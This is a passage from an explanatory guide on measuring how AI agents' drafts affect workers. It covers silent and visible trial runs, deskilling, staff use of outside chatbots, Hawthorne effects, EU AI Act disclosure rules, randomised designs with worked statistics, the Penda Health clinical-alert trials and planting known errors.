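The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but it almost disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors who found the fewest polyps did a much smaller share of the examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, three did better after working with the AI than before and three did worse. As a group, the experienced doctors had 7% lower odds of finding a polyp at the end than at the start, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. They may have lost a modest amount of skill, but probably not as much as the doctors in Poland, whose odds of finding an adenoma fell by 30% on the same kind of calculation. Neither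 figure is adjusted for differences between the patients.

Pedersen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may be temporary. A company could then get its baseline back by withdrawing the drafts for a while, but not by hiding them on every other case. This explanation is only a guess, because no study has yet measured the same doctors in both situations.

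The Norwegian trial also has problems. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group's last phase came about 17 months after its first, so improvement through ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), reports that trainees who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors.

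### What a silent run measures after a visible one

Learning raises the baseline, and loss of skill lowers it. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example holds a visible run and then hides the agent's answers again. The agent is still right on 800 of 1,000 claims, and the workers were originally right on 880. If they have learned from the drafts, they might now also be right on 24 of the 80 claims that only the agent used to get right. If they are out of practice, they might now be wrong on 5% of the claims they used to get right.

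| | Original silent run | After learning | After loss of skill | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the workers get right | 880 | 904 | 836 | 860 |
| Agreement rate | 76.0% | 78.4% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| Agent's shortfall, in percentage points | 8.0 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

In the last column, the workers are making 20 more mistakes per 1,000 claims than at the start, but a manager could easily miss this because the agreement rate is almost back where it began. Workers can also learn the agent's errors. An assessor who has read in 50 drafts that the policy excludes hire cars, when it doesn't, may keep applying that exclusion after the drafts are gone.

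To detect any of this, the company needs to record when each worker first saw the agent's output and how many drafts they have seen since. It can then compare exposed workers with colleagues who have never seen a draft, using audited answers from before and after the visible run. If accuracy changes among the exposed workers but not among their colleagues, the drafts are the likely cause. A before-and-after comparison alone, like the Polish one, can't rule out that the cases changed. Outages show, at no extra cost, how people manage without the agent, so the company should log them too.

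A company that skipped the original silent run may still be able to measure an unassisted baseline, because its old cases are on file with the answers workers gave before the agent existed. An auditor can check a sample of them to establish how often those workers were right. This works less well if the rules or the mix of cases have changed since, and it can't recover what nobody wrote down, such as how long a worker spent reading. But it is cheap, and the agent's drafts can't have influenced those answers.

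### Workers who use other AI tools

A worker who has never seen the agent's output may still be getting help from other AI tools. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian organisations in communications, energy and water between December 2025 and April 2026. They asked about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval, which is unrelated to shadow runs.

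Only one organisation had observed no use of unapproved AI tools, and its representative credited an early and thorough block on them. Leaders elsewhere described such use as common, and one put it at "close to 80 or 90% of people". Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft, edit and summarise text, including emails, which is close to a support worker's daily work. They often continued after their organisation introduced an approved tool. Some software suppliers had also switched on AI features in products the organisations already used, before anyone had assessed them. A helpdesk supplier could likewise switch on AI features in the middle of a silent run.

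These are managers' impressions that some staff at 26 organisations use chatbots, and we can't tell from them how many cases are affected. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about 30% of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Asking them not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut that by about half. The figure is three years old, and anonymous workers paid by the task have more reason to take shortcuts than employees do. Still, the study suggests that telling staff not to use AI will reduce their use of it but not end it.

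A shadow run is harder to interpret if the worker's chatbot and the company's agent use the same language model, or models with similar training. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a discounted jacket and the shop's policy is unclear about sale items. The agent interprets the policy as excluding them. The worker pastes the message and the policy into a chatbot, which gives the same interpretation, and she refuses the refund. Her answer matches the agent's even though the run is silent and she never saw it. But the match provides little independent support for this questionable interpretation, because similar models produced it both times. The old experiment with parsers showed a milder version of this effect, in which students who corrected one parser's output also agreed more with the other parser.

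As a rough illustration, suppose the insurer's workers copy a chatbot's answer on 30% of claims and decide the rest alone. The chatbot agrees with the agent 90% of the time and, like the agent, is right 80% of the time. If the claims they give the chatbot are typical, the workers' agreement with the agent rises from 76% to about 80%, and their accuracy falls from 88% to under 86%. Both changes would make the agent look better, even though it hadn't influenced anyone. The figures would change less if workers checked the chatbot's answers.

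Whether this spoils the baseline depends on what the company wants to know. If workers will keep using chatbots anyway, then a worker with a chatbot is the current standard that the agent should have to beat. But the company shouldn't call these workers' performance unassisted, and it shouldn't treat agreement between the worker and the agent as independent confirmation.

Network logs are the obvious way to check whether workers are using chatbots. Several of the Australian organisations used monitoring software that flags visits to chatbots and uploads of documents, and at one, it raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The software misses workers who type the question into their own phones, and some leaders feared that strict blocking would push people to do this. The reply editor can record when a worker pastes a long passage all at once, but workers also paste from approved templates.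 An anonymous survey that promises nobody will get into trouble may uncover use that the logs miss.

The company can also run two or three popular chatbots on the same cases and check whether workers' replies resemble the chatbots' more than replies from before 2022 did. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers, which workers could have reached on their own. If workers and chatbots keep citing the same non-existent clause, somebody is probably copying. For a cleaner estimate, a few workers could handle a sample of closed cases in a room without phones or outside internet access, but they would know they were being tested, which may change their work in another way.

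### Workers who know about the comparison

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour because they know they are being studied. It is named after an American telephone-equipment factory where researchers varied the lighting in the 1920s. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, re-examined the original lighting data and found only hints of something subtler than the striking pattern in the usual story, in which output rose whether the lighting was made brighter or dimmer.

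Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne effect*, asked patients in Tanzania what their doctor had done during the consultation. By the patients' accounts, quality rose by 13 percentage points when a research team arrived to observe, then returned to about its earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) reviewed 19 studies in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* and concluded that taking part in research can change behaviour, but that little is certain about when, why or by how much. A log that silently copies a worker's replies is also a much weaker reminder of being watched than an observer in the room.

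The John Henry effect, in which people work harder because they believe they are competing with their replacement, may be closer to what happens in a shadow run. It is named after a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, won, and died of exhaustion. Saretsky (1972), in *The OEO P.C. Experiment and the John Henry Effect*, used the name for teachers of the ordinary comparison classes in an American experiment that paid private companies to teach reading and maths. These teachers had reason to fear for their jobs, and Saretsky argued that their pupils did unusually well that year because the teachers worked harder.

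This explanation came after the fact, and the evidence for the effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Workers who expect to lose their jobs might also stop caring, which would lower the baseline. Even so, some workers would very likely respond to being told that an agent was being tested for their job.

If extra effort raised the insurer's workers from 88% to 90%, the agent's shortfall would grow from 8 points to 10. This error would make the company more cautious about letting the agent act alone, but it could also lead the company to reject an agent that is better than its workers usually are. If workers know about both a silent run and a visible one, and that knowledge affects them equally in each, the difference between the two runs still fairly measures the drafts' effect.

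The audit of old cases also lets the company compare accuracy and time per case in the weeks before it announced the trial with the first weeks after and with later weeks. A jump that soon fades suggests the Hawthorne effect, and the company can leave out those first weeks. A John Henry effect may last as long as the threat does, so a baseline that stays high could reflect either continued extra effort or a real improvement. Starting the run on a different date in each team, and telling each team shortly before its own start, helps separate the effect of the announcement from changes in the season or the cases, provided the teams don't talk to each other much.

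### When staff must be told

The simplest way to avoid these effects would be to tell nobody, but the law may forbid that. In the EU, Article 26(7) of the AI Act covers the use of high-risk AI systems at work. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, before putting such a system into service or using it at the workplace, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that staff will be "subject to" it.

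This duty does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 (EUR-Lex) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The list covers specific uses, such as assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, so most agents that answer support emails will probably never fall under it. But it also covers systems for evaluating workers' performance, and a shadow run can become one. If a manager uses the agent's answers to rank assessors by how often they disagree with it, the company is using the agent to evaluate its staff. If the company compares only team totals, it is less clear that assessors are "subject to" the agent. Comparing only totals therefore reduces the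 legal risk, and it also gives workers less reason to compete with the agent.

The Act has separate rules for testing a high-risk system on real cases before launch. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* page, the provider needs a testing plan approved by the authorities, who usually approve it by not objecting within 30 days. The test may last six months and be extended once for another six. It doesn't count as putting the system into service. However, the test can't be kept secret from its subjects, because they must first give informed consent, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* page.

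Even before December 2027, employers may have to inform or consult staff about decisions to use AI. Recital 92 of the Act leaves in place other EU and national laws that require this, and those laws don't depend on the high-risk list. A company planning even a small silent run should check them first.

The company can tell workers about the trial without showing them the agent's answers. The notice can state when an agent will start processing copies of their cases, what the company will record, who will read it and how long the trial will last. The company can also promise that nobody will use the results to rate individuals, and explain that it is hiding the agent's answers so that it can measure the agent and the workers fairly. The notice should leave out interim results. If assessors heard in a team meeting that the agent refuses far more windscreen claims than they do, they could handle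 the next one differently, even without having seen any of the agent's drafts.

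## Trial designs that combine hidden and visible cases

To find out whether an agent's drafts help, an organisation needs results from workers who see them and workers who don't. It can run a silent phase and then a visible one, hide the output at random, record the worker's answer before revealing the agent's, or ask raters to score both answers without knowing which is which. These designs work well together, and the organisation can also plant errors in the drafts to see how many its workers catch.

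### A silent phase, then a visible one

The simplest design is to hide the agent's drafts for a few weeks, audit a sample of cases, and then show the drafts to everybody, keeping the same version of the agent throughout. The hidden phase comes first so that the baseline comes from workers who have never seen a draft, but they have to work without the agent's help during those weeks.

The weakness of this design is that any other change between the phases looks like an effect of the drafts. Suppose the insurer's unassisted workers agree with the agent on 90% of windscreen claims and 70% of other claims. If 30% of claims are for windscreens, agreement is 76% while the drafts are hidden. If a hailstorm raises that share to 50% in the visible phase, agreement would reach 80% even with the drafts still hidden, so the hailstorm would add 4 points that could be mistaken for an effect of the drafts.

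The insurer can choose to compare windscreen claims only with other windscreen claims, but it can't adjust for changes it hasn't noticed. It is better to stagger the switch from hidden to visible drafts. If half the teams start seeing drafts in March and the other half in April, the insurer has results for both hidden and visible drafts in March.

### Hiding the output at random

Random hiding avoids the problem altogether, because hidden and visible cases arrive in the same weeks.

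1. When a case arrives, the software assigns it at random to be hidden or visible.
2. The agent processes every case and saves its answer, including on hidden cases.
3. The worker sees a draft only on the visible cases.
4. An auditor checks a sample of both kinds without knowing which is which.
5. The analyst compares the two groups as the software assigned them, even if a worker saw a hidden draft by accident.

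All messages from one customer should go into the same group. Otherwise a worker could read a draft for one message and use it in a supposedly unassisted reply to the next. If this still happens by accident, the case should stay in the hidden group. Such accidents may happen more often on difficult cases, so dropping them would make the hidden group look easier than it was.

Suppose the insurer hides the agent's answer on 200 of its 1,000 claims and gets the same agreement rates as before, 76% on hidden claims and 84.8% on visible ones. The gap is 8.8 points. Its standard error, which shows how much the gap would vary between random samples, is:

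√(0.76 × 0.24 / 200 + 0.848 × 0.152 / 800) ≈ 0.033

A 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 2.4 to 15.2 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small hidden group. Hiding 500 claims narrows the interval to about 3.9 to 13.7 points.

Hiding the drafts on the extra 300 claims would lead to only two or three more wrong decisions, because the drafts raised the workers' accuracy from 88% to 88.8%. If the workers were the careless ones whom the drafts made less accurate, hiding the drafts on those claims would prevent about ten wrong decisions.

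But 1,000 claims are far too few to measure such a small change in accuracy. If the insurer audited all 1,000, with 500 in each group, the interval for that 0.8-point gain would run from about −3.2 to 4.8 points. It would need roughly 25,000 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. A trial can therefore show quite quickly that drafts change workers' answers, but it can take months to show whether the answers improve.

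### By case or by worker

The insurer could instead hide the agent from some workers altogether. Suppose 20 workers handle 50 claims each, and ten of them, chosen at random, never see a draft. A strict worker is strict on most claims, so the insurer learns less from 50 claims handled by one person than from 50 claims handled by 50 people.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between workers. The design effect is the factor by which it increases the number of cases a trial needs:

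design effect = 1 + (cases per worker − 1) × intraclass correlation

With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The 1,000 claims therefore give about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the interval for the 8.8-point gap widens to about −0.3 to 17.9. The insurer could no longer rule out that the drafts had no effect on agreement.

Giving each worker more claims adds little information. If each worker handled 100 claims instead of 50, the trial would be as informative as about 336 independent claims, whereas doubling the number of workers would make it as informative as 580. Hiding suggestions by case avoids most of this loss of information because every worker handles both hidden and visible claims, and a strict assessor is strict on both.

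The drawback of hiding by case is spillover. Workers who see drafts on half their claims may start to reason like the agent on the other half. If that raised agreement on the hidden claims from 76% to 79%, the gap in agreement between visible and hidden claims would shrink from 8.8 points to 5.8, even though the agent was influencing workers more.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that hiding drafts case by case can give misleading results even if workers handle the hidden cases as before. People who see half the drafts get used to them more slowly than people who see them all. Suppose drafts raise agreement by 5 points at first, and steady exposure adds another 10. In a simple version of their model, half the exposure adds only about 5, so the trial would measure a rise of about 10 points when full use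 would produce 15. If workers instead learn to ignore the drafts, the trial overstates the effect. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

In the proposed "stepped double wedge" design, some workers always see the output, some never do, some start seeing it on different dates, and some stop on different dates. Comparing new starters with people who have never seen the output shows its immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new starters shows how much habit adds to that effect. Comparing people who have just stopped with those who never started shows whether exposure has left them better or worse at working alone.

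The double wedge needs many workers. In simulations where reliance on the algorithm grew with use, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than hiding by case did only when the trial had enough workers: at least 175 if the growth was strong, and about 3,700 if it was weak. A trial that splits workers into "always" and "never" groups needs fewer workers, but can't separate those effects.

With 20 workers, the insurer is probably better off hiding the agent's suggestions by case and accepting that spillover may distort the gap. A company with several hundred workers has enough to assign by worker, and should do so if it expects them to learn from the agent.

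### The Penda Health study

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, assigned groups by clinician in its trial of AI Consult, a safety check built on OpenAI's GPT-4o (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The clinician takes a history, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment as usual. Whenever she finishes a section of the record, the software checks it and returns green for no concern, yellow for advice she may open or ignore, or red for a serious problem. She must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she need not change her decision.

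Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to see the alerts. For the others, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. After some departures, 57 clinicians saw alerts and 49 did not. The trial ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know which clinicians had seen alerts, or that the study was about an AI tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who saw the alerts.

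| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after that (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 14 |

Most results changed little when Korom and colleagues allowed for differences between clinicians and clinics. However, the reduction in history-taking errors shrank to about 25%, and the result for tests was no longer statistically significant.

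At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. Some clinicians got their alerts late because the system was slow, and others wrote up their notes after the patient had moved on. Penda made the software faster, had colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't. The later error reductions therefore reflect the combined effect of the alerts and the coaching.

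Clinicians who saw the alerts also learned to avoid triggering them. The share of their visits in which the first check of any section came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the trial, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for clinicians who didn't see the alerts. If Penda had hidden alerts visit by visit, clinicians would have carried these habits into the visits without alerts, and the measured benefit would have been smaller. But assigning by clinician didn't completely prevent spillover. One clinician reported better notes and "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

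Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because clinicians who saw alerts wrote longer notes and the physicians judged the care from the records alone. Visits with alerts also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. About eight days later, 3.8% of the patients in the alert group who answered a follow-up call were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

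Hiding alerts from clinicians can also endanger patients. In this trial, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician in the hidden group. The software had logged several red alerts, which the clinician couldn't see, to examine the heart and lungs more closely. An infant in the group with visible alerts also died, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts.

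OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the visits. Several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The blind ratings and random assignment partly protect against bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result.

AI Consult also criticised the clinicians' work rather than drafting it. Clinicians had usually written something before an alert appeared, whereas a support worker may open a ticket and find a finished reply. The study is good evidence that an organisation can run hidden and visible groups side by side in live work, but it can't show how much seeing drafts would raise agreement.

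### The follow-up trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested almost the same tool at 16 Penda clinics, with funding from the Gates Foundation. They randomly assigned each of 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, because a clinician who switched between the two could still be influenced by the tool when working without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

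The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were uneven. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other. Such imbalances are a risk when a trial assigns about 100 clinicians instead of thousands of patients.

A panel of physicians again preferred the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. The panel didn't know which clinicians had used it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. These better decisions didn't produce a measurable benefit for patients, though the trial was too small to detect a modest one.

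Keeping the groups apart was difficult. Clinicians from both groups saw the same patient in 306 visits, and a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians who weren't supposed to have it. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the group without the tool may have been using it the week before.

The researchers planned the trial assuming a design effect of 1.5 at about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an intraclass correlation of only 0.006. With that correlation, the insurer's design effect would be about 1.3 instead of 3.45, and assigning by worker would reduce precision only slightly. But treatment failure is rare and depends heavily on the patient, while agreement with an agent may depend more on the worker's habits. The insurer should calculate the correlation from its own silent phase before choosing a design.

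### Scoring both answers blind

Blind raters can also compare the agent's answer with the worker's. For a sample of hidden cases, the organisation removes names, signatures and anything else that reveals who wrote each answer, then shows raters the two answers in random order. At least two raters score each answer for accuracy, completeness and possible harm. On the earlier login ticket, for example, a rater could give full marks to both solutions.

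This method shows which of two independent answers is better. To measure how much drafts help workers, the raters also need to score the final answers from visible cases.

The main burden is the raters' time. Two raters scoring two answers to each of 200 tickets produce 800 ratings, which take 40 hours at three minutes each. Style can also reveal the source of an answer. GPT-4's replies to cancer patients were about five times as long as the oncologists' own, so a rater would soon learn to tell them apart. Asking raters to guess the source of each answer is an easy way to check whether the blinding worked.

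Experts also disagree. In the first Penda study, pairs of physicians agreed on whether a visit contained an error with a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29, despite training and worked examples. Random rating mistakes usually make real differences look smaller. If raters misjudge 20% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a true 10-point difference in error rates appears as 6 points.

Language models could do the rating more cheaply. Korom and colleagues tried two of OpenAI's models, which agreed with the physicians more than the physicians agreed with each other. The reduction in treatment errors was 19% and 22% by the models' ratings, compared with 13% by the physicians'. But AI Consult also ran on an OpenAI model, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly. A model from another developer, checked against human ratings on some of the cases, would be a safer choice.

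### Recording the worker's answer first

An organisation can also have each worker answer twice, before and after seeing the draft, as in the advice-taking experiments. People in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also rated their confidence each time, which can show when advice makes someone surer of an answer they don't change. On a support desk, the software could hide the draft until the worker has entered a short decision, such as "refund $100".

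This design shows which individual answers changed, while randomly hiding suggestions gives only group totals. With an audit, the insurer could identify the 48 claims on which workers corrected a mistake and the 40 on which they abandoned a right answer.

Answering first may make people less willing to use an AI's advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, while the other eight recorded their answers before seeing the results and could then revise them.

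| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The radiologists who answered first revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. If both groups would have agreed with the AI equally often without help, those who saw its results at once must have switched to its answer in about a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. This estimate is rough because the groups were small and made up of different people. Both groups spent just over three minutes per image on average, so answering first didn't noticeably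 slow the radiologists down.

If the insurer's workers answered before seeing the drafts and then switched to the draft's answer in only 5% of disagreements, agreement would rise from 76% to 77.2%. The insurer might conclude that drafts hardly affect its staff, although agreement reaches 84.8% when workers see the drafts from the start.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons why people may stick to a first answer. A worker who has written a refusal may not want to waste that work or admit she was wrong. She may look for evidence that supports her answer and overlook the rest. Changing the answer also takes effort, because she has to reopen a case she thought she had finished. People also tend to regret a bad result more if it came from reversing a decision.

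In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. If people at one level adopted it 40% of the time, people one level higher would do so about 28% of the time. This correlation doesn't show that writing down an answer makes people more confident in it.

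Lower uptake is useful when the advice is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. People shown its suggestion from the start followed it in 64% of these cases, compared with 48% for people who had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see it.

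Those figures combine the three methods, so they don't show the separate effect of answering first. The three methods didn't differ significantly, and they didn't improve accuracy across all the questions. People also tended to do worse on questions the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked better, so a method that helps with those questions could be hard to keep in daily use.

Later tests also suggest that the order matters, but not always much. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians who got the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher on diagnosis than clinicians without it, and those who got it second scored 6.8 points higher. The 3-point difference could be due to chance. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who read customer reviews first often didn't change their opinion at all after seeing an AI summary of them, while people who saw the summary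 first agreed with it more.

An answer-first trial therefore probably underestimates how much drafts influence workers in an ordinary visible run. The insurer can check this by randomly assigning claims to three groups: hidden, visible from the start, and visible after a first answer. If first answers in the third group are less accurate than those in the hidden group, workers may be trying less hard because they know they will see the agent's answer.

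### Planting known errors

None of these designs directly measures how closely workers check the drafts. For that, the organisation can put deliberate mistakes into a few visible drafts and count how many the workers catch. Buçinca and colleagues did this with invented meals, so nobody could come to harm, but in live work a missed error could reach a customer.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, including misapplied rules and missing warnings. If they are all obvious typos, workers will look more careful than they are.

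The insurer can use this result to correct the count of rejected drafts. In the earlier example, workers rejected only four of the better agent's 1,000 drafts, although 20 were wrong. If they also miss 40 of 50 planted errors, the insurer can estimate that they catch a fifth of mistakes, so four rejections imply about 20 wrong drafts. But with 50 planted errors, the interval for the share that workers miss is about 69% to 91%, so the true number of wrong drafts could be from about 13 to 45. Allowing for chance in the four rejections would widen that range.

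Planting false drafts can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. Twenty per 1,000 would double the mistakes in the better agent's output, and workers who notice may check more closely. Planting fewer drafts over several weeks disturbs the run less but takes longer to give a useful estimate.

Live work needs these safeguards:

- Use closed or invented cases where possible, and never plant an error in a case that involves urgent danger, medical advice or a vulnerable customer.
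- Have the software hold every reply based on a planted draft until a second person has checked it, and test that hold before the trial starts.
- Tell staff in advance that some drafts will contain deliberate errors, without saying which, and don't use the results to discipline anyone.
- Show the worker the correct answer as soon as they have responded, so that they don't learn a false rule from the test.
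- Keep planted drafts out of the agreement rate and out of any data used to train the agent.
- Give someone outside the project the power to stop the trial. Agweyu and colleagues had an independent safety board that reviewed their trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend ending it.

If the software can't reliably hold a reply, the organisation should plant errors only in practice cases. Workers may check practice cases more carefully than real ones, so they are likely to miss a smaller share of errors in them than in real cases.
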